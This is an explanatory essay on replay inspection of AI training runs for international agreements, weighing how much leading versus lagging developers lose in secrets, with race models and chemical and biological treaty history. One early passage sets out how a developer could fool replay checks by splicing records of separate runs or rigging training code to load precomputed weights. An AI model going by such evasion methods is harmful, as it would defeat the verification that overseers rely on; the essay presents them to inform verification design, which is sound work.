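# Why leading and lagging AI developers value secrecy differently under replay inspection

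## What replay inspection is and what it can reveal

Replay inspection is a proposed way of checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer keeps records of the training, an inspector picks out parts of it, and a computer reruns those parts to see whether the results match the records. Researchers mostly call it partial re-execution. They are interested in it largely because states may make agreements on AI, and a promise to stay within some limit when training a model would be hard to rely on if nobody could check it.

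The computer doing the checking needs the developer's code, data and model, which are what a competitor would most like to have. A developer deciding whether to accept inspection will want to know who is inspecting, what they could take and where it might end up. Its decision may also depend on whether it is ahead or behind, since a developer that is behind has more to learn from its rival's work.

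### How a replay works

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of data, calculates how to change the weights so that the model does better on that batch, and updates them. A large run repeats this up to millions of times over weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips, or far more for the most advanced models.

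During training, the developer saves copies of the run's state, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, the running figures that many training programs use to work out the size of the next step. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. Anyone who has the first checkpoint, the code, the settings and the right batches of data can recompute that segment without rerunning the rest of training, and should arrive at the second checkpoint.

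Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a detailed proposal for policing AI training around this idea, which he adapted from a 2021 scheme for proving who trained a model. He gives four reasons why an inspector cannot just repeat the whole run: it would take as much computing as the original, the developer would probably refuse to reveal the material, small hardware errors would make the two runs drift apart, and a cheat might construct a false record that ends at the right weights. Replaying short segments takes less computing and keeps the drift small, but it does not solve the secrecy or forgery problems.

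To start the procedure, the inspected developer prepares what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings and random seed, the data in the order the run used it, and the series of saved states. At this point it has to hand over only a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of the files. Reconstructing the files from the fingerprint is infeasible, and any change to the files produces a different fingerprint. The developer can therefore keep its records private at this stage, but it cannot later replace them with more favorable ones.

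*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for scientists who check one another's training runs, shows how to record a run for later checking. At the end of each epoch (normally one pass through the training data), the scientist hashes the saved states and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash is left, which the scientist publishes. The scientist can later prove that a given saved state belongs to the run by showing that state and the few hashes along its branch, and so can reveal one segment without revealing its neighbours.

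The inspector chooses which segments to replay only after the developer's commitment, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* selects the segments at random using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a shared ledger. The inspector has to replay more segments to catch smaller violations. Suppose a developer has falsified 5% of its segments and a replay always exposes a false one. Sixty random draws will then hit at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the developer has falsified only 1%, the probability falls to about 45%.

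For each chosen segment, the inspected party supplies the starting state, the batches and the code. The inspector checks the records against the commitment, loads the saved state, runs the steps and compares the result with the recorded end state. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the replayed and recorded final weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. This is ‖W′ − W‖ relative to ‖W − W₀‖, where W₀ is the recorded start, W the recorded end and W′ the replayed end. The test has to allow some tolerance because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, a correct computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with different scheduling.

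A match is good but not conclusive evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to cheat. A developer could join the records of separate runs, so that only the joins are false and a random sample will rarely include one. It could also write "training" code that loads weights it had computed beforehand and hidden in the data. The countermeasures include random starting weights and a random data order that the inspector can confirm, a test of whether each saved state has memorised the data used just before it was saved, and a search of the code and data for tricks. Shavit would also have the developer commit to its data before training begins, though he sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes.

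Baker and colleagues call these defences heuristic and the experiments on them limited. The defences also reduce the developer's secrecy. The inspector wants to run a test that takes little compute on every segment to catch a glued record, and a person or a program has to read the code to catch rigged code. The inspection then extends beyond the small sample, and how much secrecy the developer loses depends largely on whether a sealed facility can do the examining and return only a verdict.

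### Which rules it could serve

Replay establishes that a declared run happened as declared. Baker and colleagues think a verifier needs to know three more things: whether the declared run obeys the rule, whether known data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. An inspector who relied only on replay would miss a secret run. To catch such runs, Shavit proposes software built into the chips that occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in memory, for which the developer must later produce a matching transcript.

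Within those limits, replay could support quite different rules. One is a cap on the computing that goes into a single model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier re-runs a sample of the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Replay could also support a rule that requires safety tests before release by tying the tested model to the run that produced it, which makes it harder to submit a tamer model for the test. Shavit's list also includes rules on the training data, such as a ban on code for breaking into computers, and on the share of training by reinforcement learning.

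The choice of rule affects how much the inspector has to see. The total number of computing operations is about the least revealing fact an inspector could ask for, but it may be becoming less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the argument that efficient new open-weight models have made the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations "structurally obsolete" as a mark of systemic risk, and predicts that compute rules will eventually have to be supplemented with capability tests or checks on outputs. Rules about data and training methods would require the inspector to see even more of the material that developers guard.

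No treaty provides for replay inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) says that the need and political will for agreements between jurisdictions might arise in future. The technology is also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they review still need years of research, and they call the mutually trusted computing that replay requires "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Because no state has yet accepted or refused a replay under a treaty, claims about how developers would respond have to rest on proposals and on older kinds of inspection.

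### What the inspector might learn

A developer could lose two kinds of secrets. Method secrets are know-how, such as the design of a model, a recipe for mixing data, or a way of keeping a huge run stable. Position secrets are facts about how strong, weak or dependent the developer is, and their disclosure can hurt the developer even if they reveal no technique to copy. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors at a military base may learn about the host's capabilities and vulnerabilities, or find out that it has been bluffing about its power. They also cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would disclose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime.

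Replay needs four kinds of input. The secrets in the table are inferred from what each input contains, because no source lists them for replay.

| Input | Use in the replay | Method secrets at risk | Position secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Carries out the training steps | Model design, training algorithm, efficiency tricks | Reliance on particular chips or software |
| Settings | Fix the step size, batch size, random seed and so on | Tuning that took costly experiments to find | Planned length and scale of the run |
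| Data | Feeds each step, in the recorded order | Choice, mix and filtering of sources; recipes for synthetic data | Reliance on a supplier or on another firm's model; military purposes |
| Weights, with optimizer state | Mark the start and end of the segment | The product of all the methods, usable without understanding them | How capable the model is at that stage, and where it fails |

Replaying a single sampled segment uses a small fraction of the training data, but it needs a complete set of weights and working training code. Baker and colleagues describe weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI companies, so they regard declarations of how a developer uses its computing as highly sensitive. Replay is sensitive for the same reason, since it examines how the computing was used. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of which data centres a developer owns less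 sensitive. An enemy could use a list of data centres to pick targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger.

This problem is generally called the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance can also help a rival. Harack and colleagues say its severity depends on three conditions in particular: how sensitive the information is, how specific the method is, and how much the rival's intelligence services could find out anyway. A check that proved compliance and disclosed nothing else might involve no trade-off, and an inspection does no harm if it reveals only what the rival already knows. An open replay, in which the inspector can read the inputs, does badly on all three conditions. The inputs are sensitive, they contain far more than the yes-or-no answer the inspector came for,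 and, according to Harack and colleagues, states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing by spying.

Baker and colleagues write that, historically, verification methods had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, only "to a lesser extent", leaks of trade secrets. If that holds for AI, governments might accept some commercial loss for the sake of an agreement. But security secrets and trade secrets are harder to tell apart in AI than they were for missiles. Baker and colleagues say that owning a company's weights and algorithms brings economic benefits directly and "perhaps eventually" strategic ones. A government that believes this will treat the theft of a training method as a security leak, even if the method was a company's trade secret.

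### Who inspects, and how secrets could reach a rival

An inspected party's secrecy cost is the loss it expects because inspection may pass information to a rival. It depends on what the inspector sees and on how directly information can pass from the inspector to a competing developer, which varies between arrangements.

Information reaches a competitor most directly when the inspector is a rival state. The inspectors report to a government that may have its own AI programme, or companies it wants to help, so the information gets there even if the inspection works as intended. Two powers also usually inspect each other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other 95% of the time. Multilateral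 treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases.

An international body can stand between the two sides, but its staff still have home countries and may later take other jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. They raise this as a problem of keeping staff, but it is also a secrecy problem, because the company that hires an inspector away may compete with one the inspector has inspected. Harack and colleagues observe that one can wipe a computer's memory after an inspection but not a person's. They suggest barring human assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years, and in extreme cases having them live and work for years in isolated sites, which they admit looks unworkable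 in most situations.

If a domestic regulator does the inspection, no foreign official needs to be in the room. This removes the most direct way for another state to learn the developer's secrets, though espionage and leaks remain possible. A company may be less reassured, since its closest competitor could be in the same city and the regulator's staff could later take jobs there. Companies have shown governments sensitive material under tight control before. Harack and colleagues mention the secure sites where Microsoft and Huawei let officials examine source code.

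The remaining possibility is an evaluator that the developer hires. The developer can choose the firm, limit its access and bind it by contract, none of which it could do with a foreign inspectorate. Secrets would most likely reach a rival through the evaluator's other clients, which may include that rival, or through employees who later change jobs. In an agreement between states, however, the other side has less reason to believe the result if the inspected party has more control over its inspector.

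## Why one replayed segment costs a leader more than a follower

Even if two competing developers accept the same inspector, the same procedure and one replayed segment each, the leader may lose more because its rival has more to learn from the exchange. If so, equal terms will suit the follower better, and the leader will want some other benefit before it agrees.

### The argument

The argument rests on four premises:

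1. A replay exposes the techniques that a developer used in the segment, and there is some chance that they will reach its rival.
2. The rival gains only from techniques that it lacks and is able to use.
3. The leader's segment contains more techniques that the follower lacks than the follower's segment contains techniques that the leader lacks.
4. Each developer cares about how far ahead or behind it is, so time saved by one is a loss to the other.

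If all four conditions hold, replaying one segment from each side will narrow the lead on average, so the leader needs more from the agreement than the follower does.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A developer can be ahead because it has more chips, while using much the same methods as everyone else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which analyzes whether developers with less computing power (compute) can compete, concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who stays at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute fully explained a lead, the two segments might expose equally few new techniques, and the asymmetry would disappear.

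But a lead in compute tends to become a lead in methods. Epoch AI points out that developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and that the richest ones can afford the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute and talent, produced modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. So the third premise probably holds for most leaders, although a leader may have fewer secret techniques than its lead in capability suggests.

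### A worked example

The secrecy cost of a replay, in months of lead, is:

*chance of a leak × number of techniques the rival lacks × months each technique would save the rival*

The following figures are illustrative, since no study appears to have measured them for replay. Suppose each replayed segment has a 20% chance of leaking to the other side, and each unfamiliar technique would save a rival half a month. The leader's segment exposes six techniques that the follower lacks, while the follower's exposes one that the leader lacks.

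- Leader's secrecy cost: 0.2 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.6 months
- Follower's secrecy cost: 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 months

Under mutual replay, the leader on average loses 0.6 months and recovers 0.1 from what it learns, a net loss of 0.5 months, and the follower gains the same amount. Four times out of five, however, the leader's segment does not leak and the follower learns nothing from it.

The leader should accept only if the agreement's other benefits, minus staff time and any delay, are worth more than 0.5 months of lead. If only the leader were inspected, the threshold would be 0.6 months. The follower could accept even if the agreement otherwise set it back by up to 0.5 months. A follower's enthusiasm for inspection is therefore weak evidence that it cares about the rule.

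The leader would mainly gain confidence that the follower is not cheating. If the follower could gain five months by secretly breaking the agreement, replay would offset the leader's 0.5-month loss by making cheating 10 percentage points less likely, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If cheating gained only one month, replay would have to make it 50 points less likely. Leaders have more reason to accept inspection under rules whose violation would greatly harm them.

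An inspector would normally replay many segments, but the leader's loss does not grow in proportion, because segments from the same run use much the same techniques and a rival gains nothing from learning a technique twice. If every segment exposes the same techniques and carries its own 20% chance of leaking, ten segments have an 89% chance of leaking at least once. The leader's expected net loss is then 2.2 months, and it can never exceed 2.5 however many segments the inspector replays. If leaks instead depend only on whether the inspection team passes on what it saw, the leader loses no more from sixty segments than from one. The leader would then do better to argue about who inspects than about how many segments they see.

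The formula counts techniques but not weights, although a leader's weights are worth more to a rival than a follower's. Access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). If the weights could leak, the example understates how much more a leader stands to lose.

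### What algorithmic secrets are worth

Half a month per technique is a guess, and published estimates constrain it only loosely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At this rate, a month of algorithmic progress is worth about 9% more compute. A follower that obtained all six of the leader's techniques would save three months, which is like having 30% more chips.

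This rate covers the whole field, including openly published methods, so it does not isolate what any one developer keeps secret. The data also end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

The RAND report suggests that secrets could be worth far more than the example assumes. It warns that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. Two years of progress at the same rate would be equivalent to having eight times as much compute, and a 20% chance of losing two years would be an expected loss of 4.8 months for the leader. But the warning is about losing insights in general, and a single segment would probably contain only part of what a developer knows, although the working code for a large run might contain much of it.

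A leak cannot save a follower more time than it would have needed to work out the technique itself, and other evidence suggests a limit of several months, even for a major advance. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. In both cases, however, the followers could see from a released product that the advance was possible. A technique that nobody outside the company suspects might take longer to rediscover.

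*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) repeats an estimate that spying brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. One replayed segment should normally give away much less than a whole espionage effort. A routine improvement could plausibly be worth half a month, but a single major technique could be worth more than the other five together.

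### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. All figures are in months of lead and remain illustrative.

| Change | Leader's secrecy cost | Follower's secrecy cost | Leader's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | loses 0.5 |
| Follower can use a quarter of what it learns | 0.15 | 0.1 | loses 0.05 |
| Follower can use a tenth of what it learns | 0.06 | 0.1 | gains 0.04 |
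| Follower also exposes an efficiency technique worth 4 months to the leader | 0.6 | 0.9 | gains 0.3 |
| Follower has already published its methods | 0.6 | 0 | loses 0.6 |
| All techniques have lost half their value | 0.3 | 0.05 | loses 0.25 |
| Follower has rediscovered five of the leader's six techniques | 0.1 | 0.1 | no change |
| Leader's segment has a 30% chance of leaking | 0.9 | 0.1 | loses 0.8 |

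A leader and a follower lose equally from a replayed segment if the follower can use only a sixth of what it learns, and the leader loses less if the follower can use less than that. A shortage of chips may limit what a follower can do with a leak. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that access to compute constrains Chinese developers, especially startups. Anthropic, which competes with those developers, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. At the rate in the RAND report, closing a tenfold gap would take about 27 months of algorithmic progress, and the six techniques in the example supply three months of it. The follower would also have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead.

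A shortage of chips does not make every technique less useful, though. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and concludes that copying has not removed the need for experiments. But most copying relies on hints and published papers. With exact code and settings from a replay, a follower could learn which experiments to skip, and that may be most useful to a developer that can run only a few. Techniques that help only in very large runs would be less useful to it. The effect of a chip shortage therefore depends on which kind of technique leaks, so a leader should not assume that a follower's shortage makes inspection safe.

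A follower with few chips has a strong incentive to use them well, so it may lead in efficiency. Epoch AI cites two innovations from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. If the leader could learn from the follower a secret technique worth four months, the leader would be the one to gain from mutual replay. It might gain more than the follower had, because it could apply the technique on many more chips.

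But DeepSeek published both methods, so a replay would not have revealed them. A follower that publishes its work loses nothing from a replay, and the leader's net loss rises to the full 0.6 months. The asymmetry can reverse only if the follower is better at something valuable and keeps it secret.

A leak may also reach a third developer outside the agreement. If that developer lacks all seven techniques and each segment has a separate 20% chance of leaking to it, on average it saves 0.7 months, the follower saves 0.6 and the leader saves 0.1. The leader then loses 0.5 months to the follower and 0.6 to the third developer, from which it learns nothing because nobody inspects that developer. The follower gains on the leader but loses 0.1 months to the third developer. That loss might worry a follower with a competitor just behind it, but the leader's position has worsened more.

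If the inspection is delayed until all the techniques have lost half their value, both sides' losses fall by half, but the leader still loses six times as much as the follower. The losses become equal only if the follower catches up on the techniques in the segment. How fast that happens determines how long a leader would want to wait.

The leader's segment may be more likely to leak than the follower's, because people will take more trouble to steal something more valuable. The example leaves this out by giving both segments the same chance of leaking. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) analyses a similar problem for an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it, but cannot then stop the buyer from using it. It proposes that software agents for the two sides negotiate inside a sealed processor that deletes everything if there is no deal. The company that supplies the processor could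 still break the seal. In the simplest case, with one supplier, the secret is safe only if (1 − *p*) × *value* ≤ *p* × *penalty*, where *p* is the chance of catching the supplier. If that chance is 50%, the processor protects only secrets worth no more than the penalty. A sealed replay facility could face the same problem, so it might protect the follower's segment but not the leader's.

On the other hand, the leader may already be losing its secrets in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain algorithmic insights, many of them through people. If a technique already has a 50% chance of reaching the follower, an inspection with a 20% chance of leaking it adds only 10 percentage points, and the leader's expected loss falls from 0.6 months to 0.3. Spies presumably concentrate on the leader, so this correction would reduce the leader's loss more than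 the follower's. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### How rivals react to what they learn

The formula counts the time a rival saves, but learning about a competitor may also lead a developer to give up, hurry, or take fewer precautions. Economists and political scientists have modeled such reactions in research races. None of the models below includes compelled inspection, so their conclusions need some adapting.

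Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, consider two equal firms working on a two-stage project. Neither knows whether the first stage is possible, and each pays a running cost while it tries. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, for instance by filing a patent. It then collects the whole prize for that stage if its rival has not solved it, but both firms can compete for the second prize. The firm can instead conceal its success and work on the second stage alone, but it may have to share the first prize if its rival also succeeds.

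The model has a single symmetric equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that both firms follow and neither would gain by abandoning. In this equilibrium, a firm discloses its solution at once if it succeeds early and conceals it if it succeeds later. A firm that has not succeeded by a certain time quits.

Firms disclose early and conceal later because continued failure gradually persuades a firm that the first stage is impossible. Early in the race, the rival will keep trying for a long time and may well succeed, so it is better to disclose and take the prize. Later, the rival is close to quitting, and disclosure would keep it in the race. In one numerical example, the firms disclose until time 0.103, conceal until 0.294 and then quit. When Song and Zhao cut the cost of research to a quarter of its original value, the firms keep trying for much longer but still conceal for only about 0.19.

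The model points to a cost that the formula misses. A leak could keep in the race a follower that was about to drop out, and the leader would lose far more than the few weeks the technique saved. Most of the model's other assumptions do not fit inspection:

- The firms decide whether and when to disclose. An inspected developer has to open whichever segment the inspector picks.
- A firm receives a prize for disclosing, and Song and Zhao have to assume that this prize is large enough for any disclosure to happen. A developer gets no prize for a leaked technique, so the agreement has to provide the benefit instead.
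- The firms are equal and can hide their successes. A leader and a follower are unequal from the start, and a replay could reveal a success.
- A firm can leave when research becomes too expensive. A state that considers AI vital to its security is much less likely to do so.

Compelled disclosure might also reduce how much research developers do. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) models partners who share a technology and divide their effort between using it and improving it. A small improvement makes using the technology more attractive, so the partners do less research, and all of them can end up worse off. Effort and payoffs are higher if partners may discard an innovation than if they must disclose it. These partners do not compete with one another, so the result does not apply directly to rivals. A leader under inspection would have a simpler reason to cut back, because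 it might expect to lose whatever it discovered.

Other models cover what happens when rivals learn how capable they are, which concerns secrets about a developer's position more than secrets about its methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its project succeeds. Otherwise the project causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team receives 1 for its own success and 1 − *e* for a rival's, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

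More information usually makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

- no team knows any capability, including its own: 0%
- each team knows only its own: 33%
- every team knows everyone's: 42%

When capabilities are public, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so it takes few if it sees a rival close behind. But public capabilities can be safer than secret ones when enmity (*e*) and the range of capabilities (*μ*) are both low. With both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

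Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a weaker state can sometimes win. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a small lead matters. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety. In the case the paper plots, the first effect outweighs the second until decisiveness reaches about 6.

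Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated the size of its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race, though a weaker state can have reasons to hide its weakness. When the gap was small and public, disclosure had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the United States to speed up its satellite programme.

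A leader could gain from showing how far ahead it is, even as it loses from exposing its methods. A replay that shows a large lead may discourage the follower from racing, but one that shows a small lead may make both developers take more risks, which adds to the leader's loss.

The same model also casts doubt on the fourth premise, that one side gains whatever the other loses. In the extreme case where the smallest lead decides the race and both states know the gap, Δ, the payoffs depend on Δ and on enmity, which the paper writes as *η*. As long as Δ is smaller than *η*, the leader's expected payoff is Δ/*η* and the follower's is (1 − *η*)Δ/*η*. A leak that narrows the gap without closing it lowers both payoffs, because the leader responds by taking fewer precautions. The leader still loses more, ten times as much when *η* is 0.9, but the follower gains only if the leak lets it overtake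 the leader.

Neither model allows information to change a state's capability, as a leaked technique would. Both also compare complete knowledge of capabilities with none, while a replay would give a partial view of one run at one time. Most importantly, they leave out any agreement that could stop states from cutting precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that information can play a different role when agreements are possible, since each state can then make its restraint depend on the other's. An inspection regime would exist to make this possible, so inspection may be less dangerous than public information is in these models.

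If the agreement failed to restrain the follower, a leak might harm both sides. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe. In the model, a moderately hostile or not very capable follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leak that helped such a follower catch up could add a second state capable of causing an accident.

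A leader might also choose to share some of its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share discoveries in exchange for restraint, and a follower that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to hold back.

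Between those extremes, a leader might accept the half month it expects to lose through mutual replay as part of what it gives up in exchange for the follower's restraint. It would still prefer to give up something else, because the pact lets it choose which discoveries to share, while a leak from a replayed segment could expose a technique it would never have offered.

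## Chemical and biological weapons inspections and American industry

The United States accepted inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997, but in 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have sent inspectors to its biological facilities. American companies were among the most advanced in the world in both fields, so technological leadership alone does not explain why the United States accepted inspections in one and rejected them in the other.

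### How the chemical treaty protects business secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Compliance is hard to check because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink can become mustard agent in a single step. Inspectors therefore have to visit ordinary commercial factories.

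Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies declare how much of the relevant chemicals they make and, in some cases, use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks these declarations through routine inspections. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group of other organic chemicals. Its rules are strictest for chemicals that are weapons themselves or can easily be made into them.

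| Group | Examples | Notice of a routine visit | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, with little or no commercial use | 24 hours | Set by an agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2 | The solvent in pen ink | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that industry now makes in bulk | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products, above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

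Most plants will rarely see an inspector. A country has to accept at most 20 routine visits a year for the two lowest groups combined. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that roughly 1,000 American plants would have to declare Schedule 3 chemicals and at least 10,000 would have to declare other organic chemicals. If those figures are right, the average plant has less than a 0.2% chance of a visit in any year.

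A government that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of a particular site, even an undeclared one. The request must state the general nature of the suspicion. The host can then negotiate how much the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. The host may cover or remove sensitive items, or restrict access to them, if it can answer the inspectors' question in some other way. Inspectors at uranium centrifuge plants work under similar limits.

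Companies can take many of the same precautions during routine visits. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests covering equipment and labels, turning off computers and planning a route that avoids unrelated work. A company can also ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and to test only for chemicals that the treaty controls, because a fuller analysis of the residue in a valve could reveal what else the company makes with the same equipment.

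Records are harder to protect than equipment. Inspectors may want to compare the raw materials a plant consumed with the products it shipped, and the Office of Technology Assessment considers access to production records arguably the greatest risk to business secrets. Companies can remove unrelated information, but they have to leave enough for inspectors to check the declaration.

### Why the chemical industry supported inspections

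Some American chemical companies had made weapons during the First World War, and they successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By 1978, however, the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported a worldwide ban. Its 180 members owned more than 90% of the country's production capacity.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why American companies supported a ban on chemical weapons: they no longer made the weapons, opposing a ban would have hurt their reputation, and joining the negotiations would let them influence the rules. The companies also hoped that the United States would relax its export controls on trade with countries that joined the treaty.

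The industry did influence the rules. In a statement quoted in *Industry strongly supports CWC*, the association said, "We helped write the provisions". The industry also helped governments try out inspections before they agreed to them. Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that American officials spent three days that year inspecting an Akzo chemical plant in West Virginia. Sweden, Hungary, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union also ran trials.

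A later trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much a spy could learn. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer, unfamiliar with the plant, whose job was to collect its secrets. He worked out enough about the production process from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment says this may be a worst case, because he had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues.

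Competitors also had easier ways to steal secrets, such as bribing a former employee. In a 1992 survey, eight of eleven chemical companies reported attempts to steal their business information, and they put the cost of six incidents at $86.25 million. Companies that had suffered thefts may have been more likely to respond, so the survey probably overstates how common theft was. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections would add only slightly to the existing threat.

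The same study found that American companies had more to lose than most because they led the world in many innovative processes, while manufacturers in many other countries used older, widely known ones. Yet in June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections. The draft treaty covered plants that produced dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed that every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be subject to random inspection, provided the procedures protected business secrets. This would have spread the burden more evenly and made it riskier for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory.

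The American government liked the proposal at first, then realised that it would expose sensitive military sites where treaty-controlled chemicals were made or stored. Some developing countries also wanted fewer inspections, to protect their young chemical industries. The negotiators extended the inspections, but by less than the industry had asked. On this question, the leading companies were more willing to accept inspection than their own government or some countries with younger industries. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that although American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem in the talks.

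The association did not speak for every American company. Small specialist firms could lose more from an inspection because some depend on a single process. Most of these firms had not followed the negotiations. In the record of a 1997 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents warned that foreign competitors would use inspections for industrial espionage. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, says the law that put the treaty into effect requires the government to protect companies' confidential information.

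### The rejection of the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, though earlier American governments helped to prepare one. The Arms Control Association recounts that George H. W. Bush's administration took part in a study of possible verification measures, and that negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 under Bill Clinton. By July 2001 the chairman of the talks had produced a compromise text. It would have countries declare some of their biological facilities and inspectors visit a random sample of them, and suspected violations would be investigated.

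On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text and that no changes would make it acceptable. He gave several reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's most fundamental argument was that the inspections would not work. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, recognisable because they must handle toxic and corrosive materials. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random list of sites, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

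He also thought that managed access would protect biological companies poorly, because their secrets can look ordinary. A plant's total capacity may reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may explain its efficiency. A company would have to cover a great deal and still could not be sure what an inspector had inferred. Covering things might also look suspicious, and a competitor could then make a false accusation that the company could refute only by doing some harm to its business.

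Mahley's third concern was biodefence, research on protection against biological attack. He said the United States had the most to lose because it had described the most extensive programme of any country in the talks. Leaving secret work out of the declarations would give a cheating country somewhere to hide a weapons programme, but declaring all of it would expose too much. He also objected to demands from some countries that members of the protocol drop export controls on one another.

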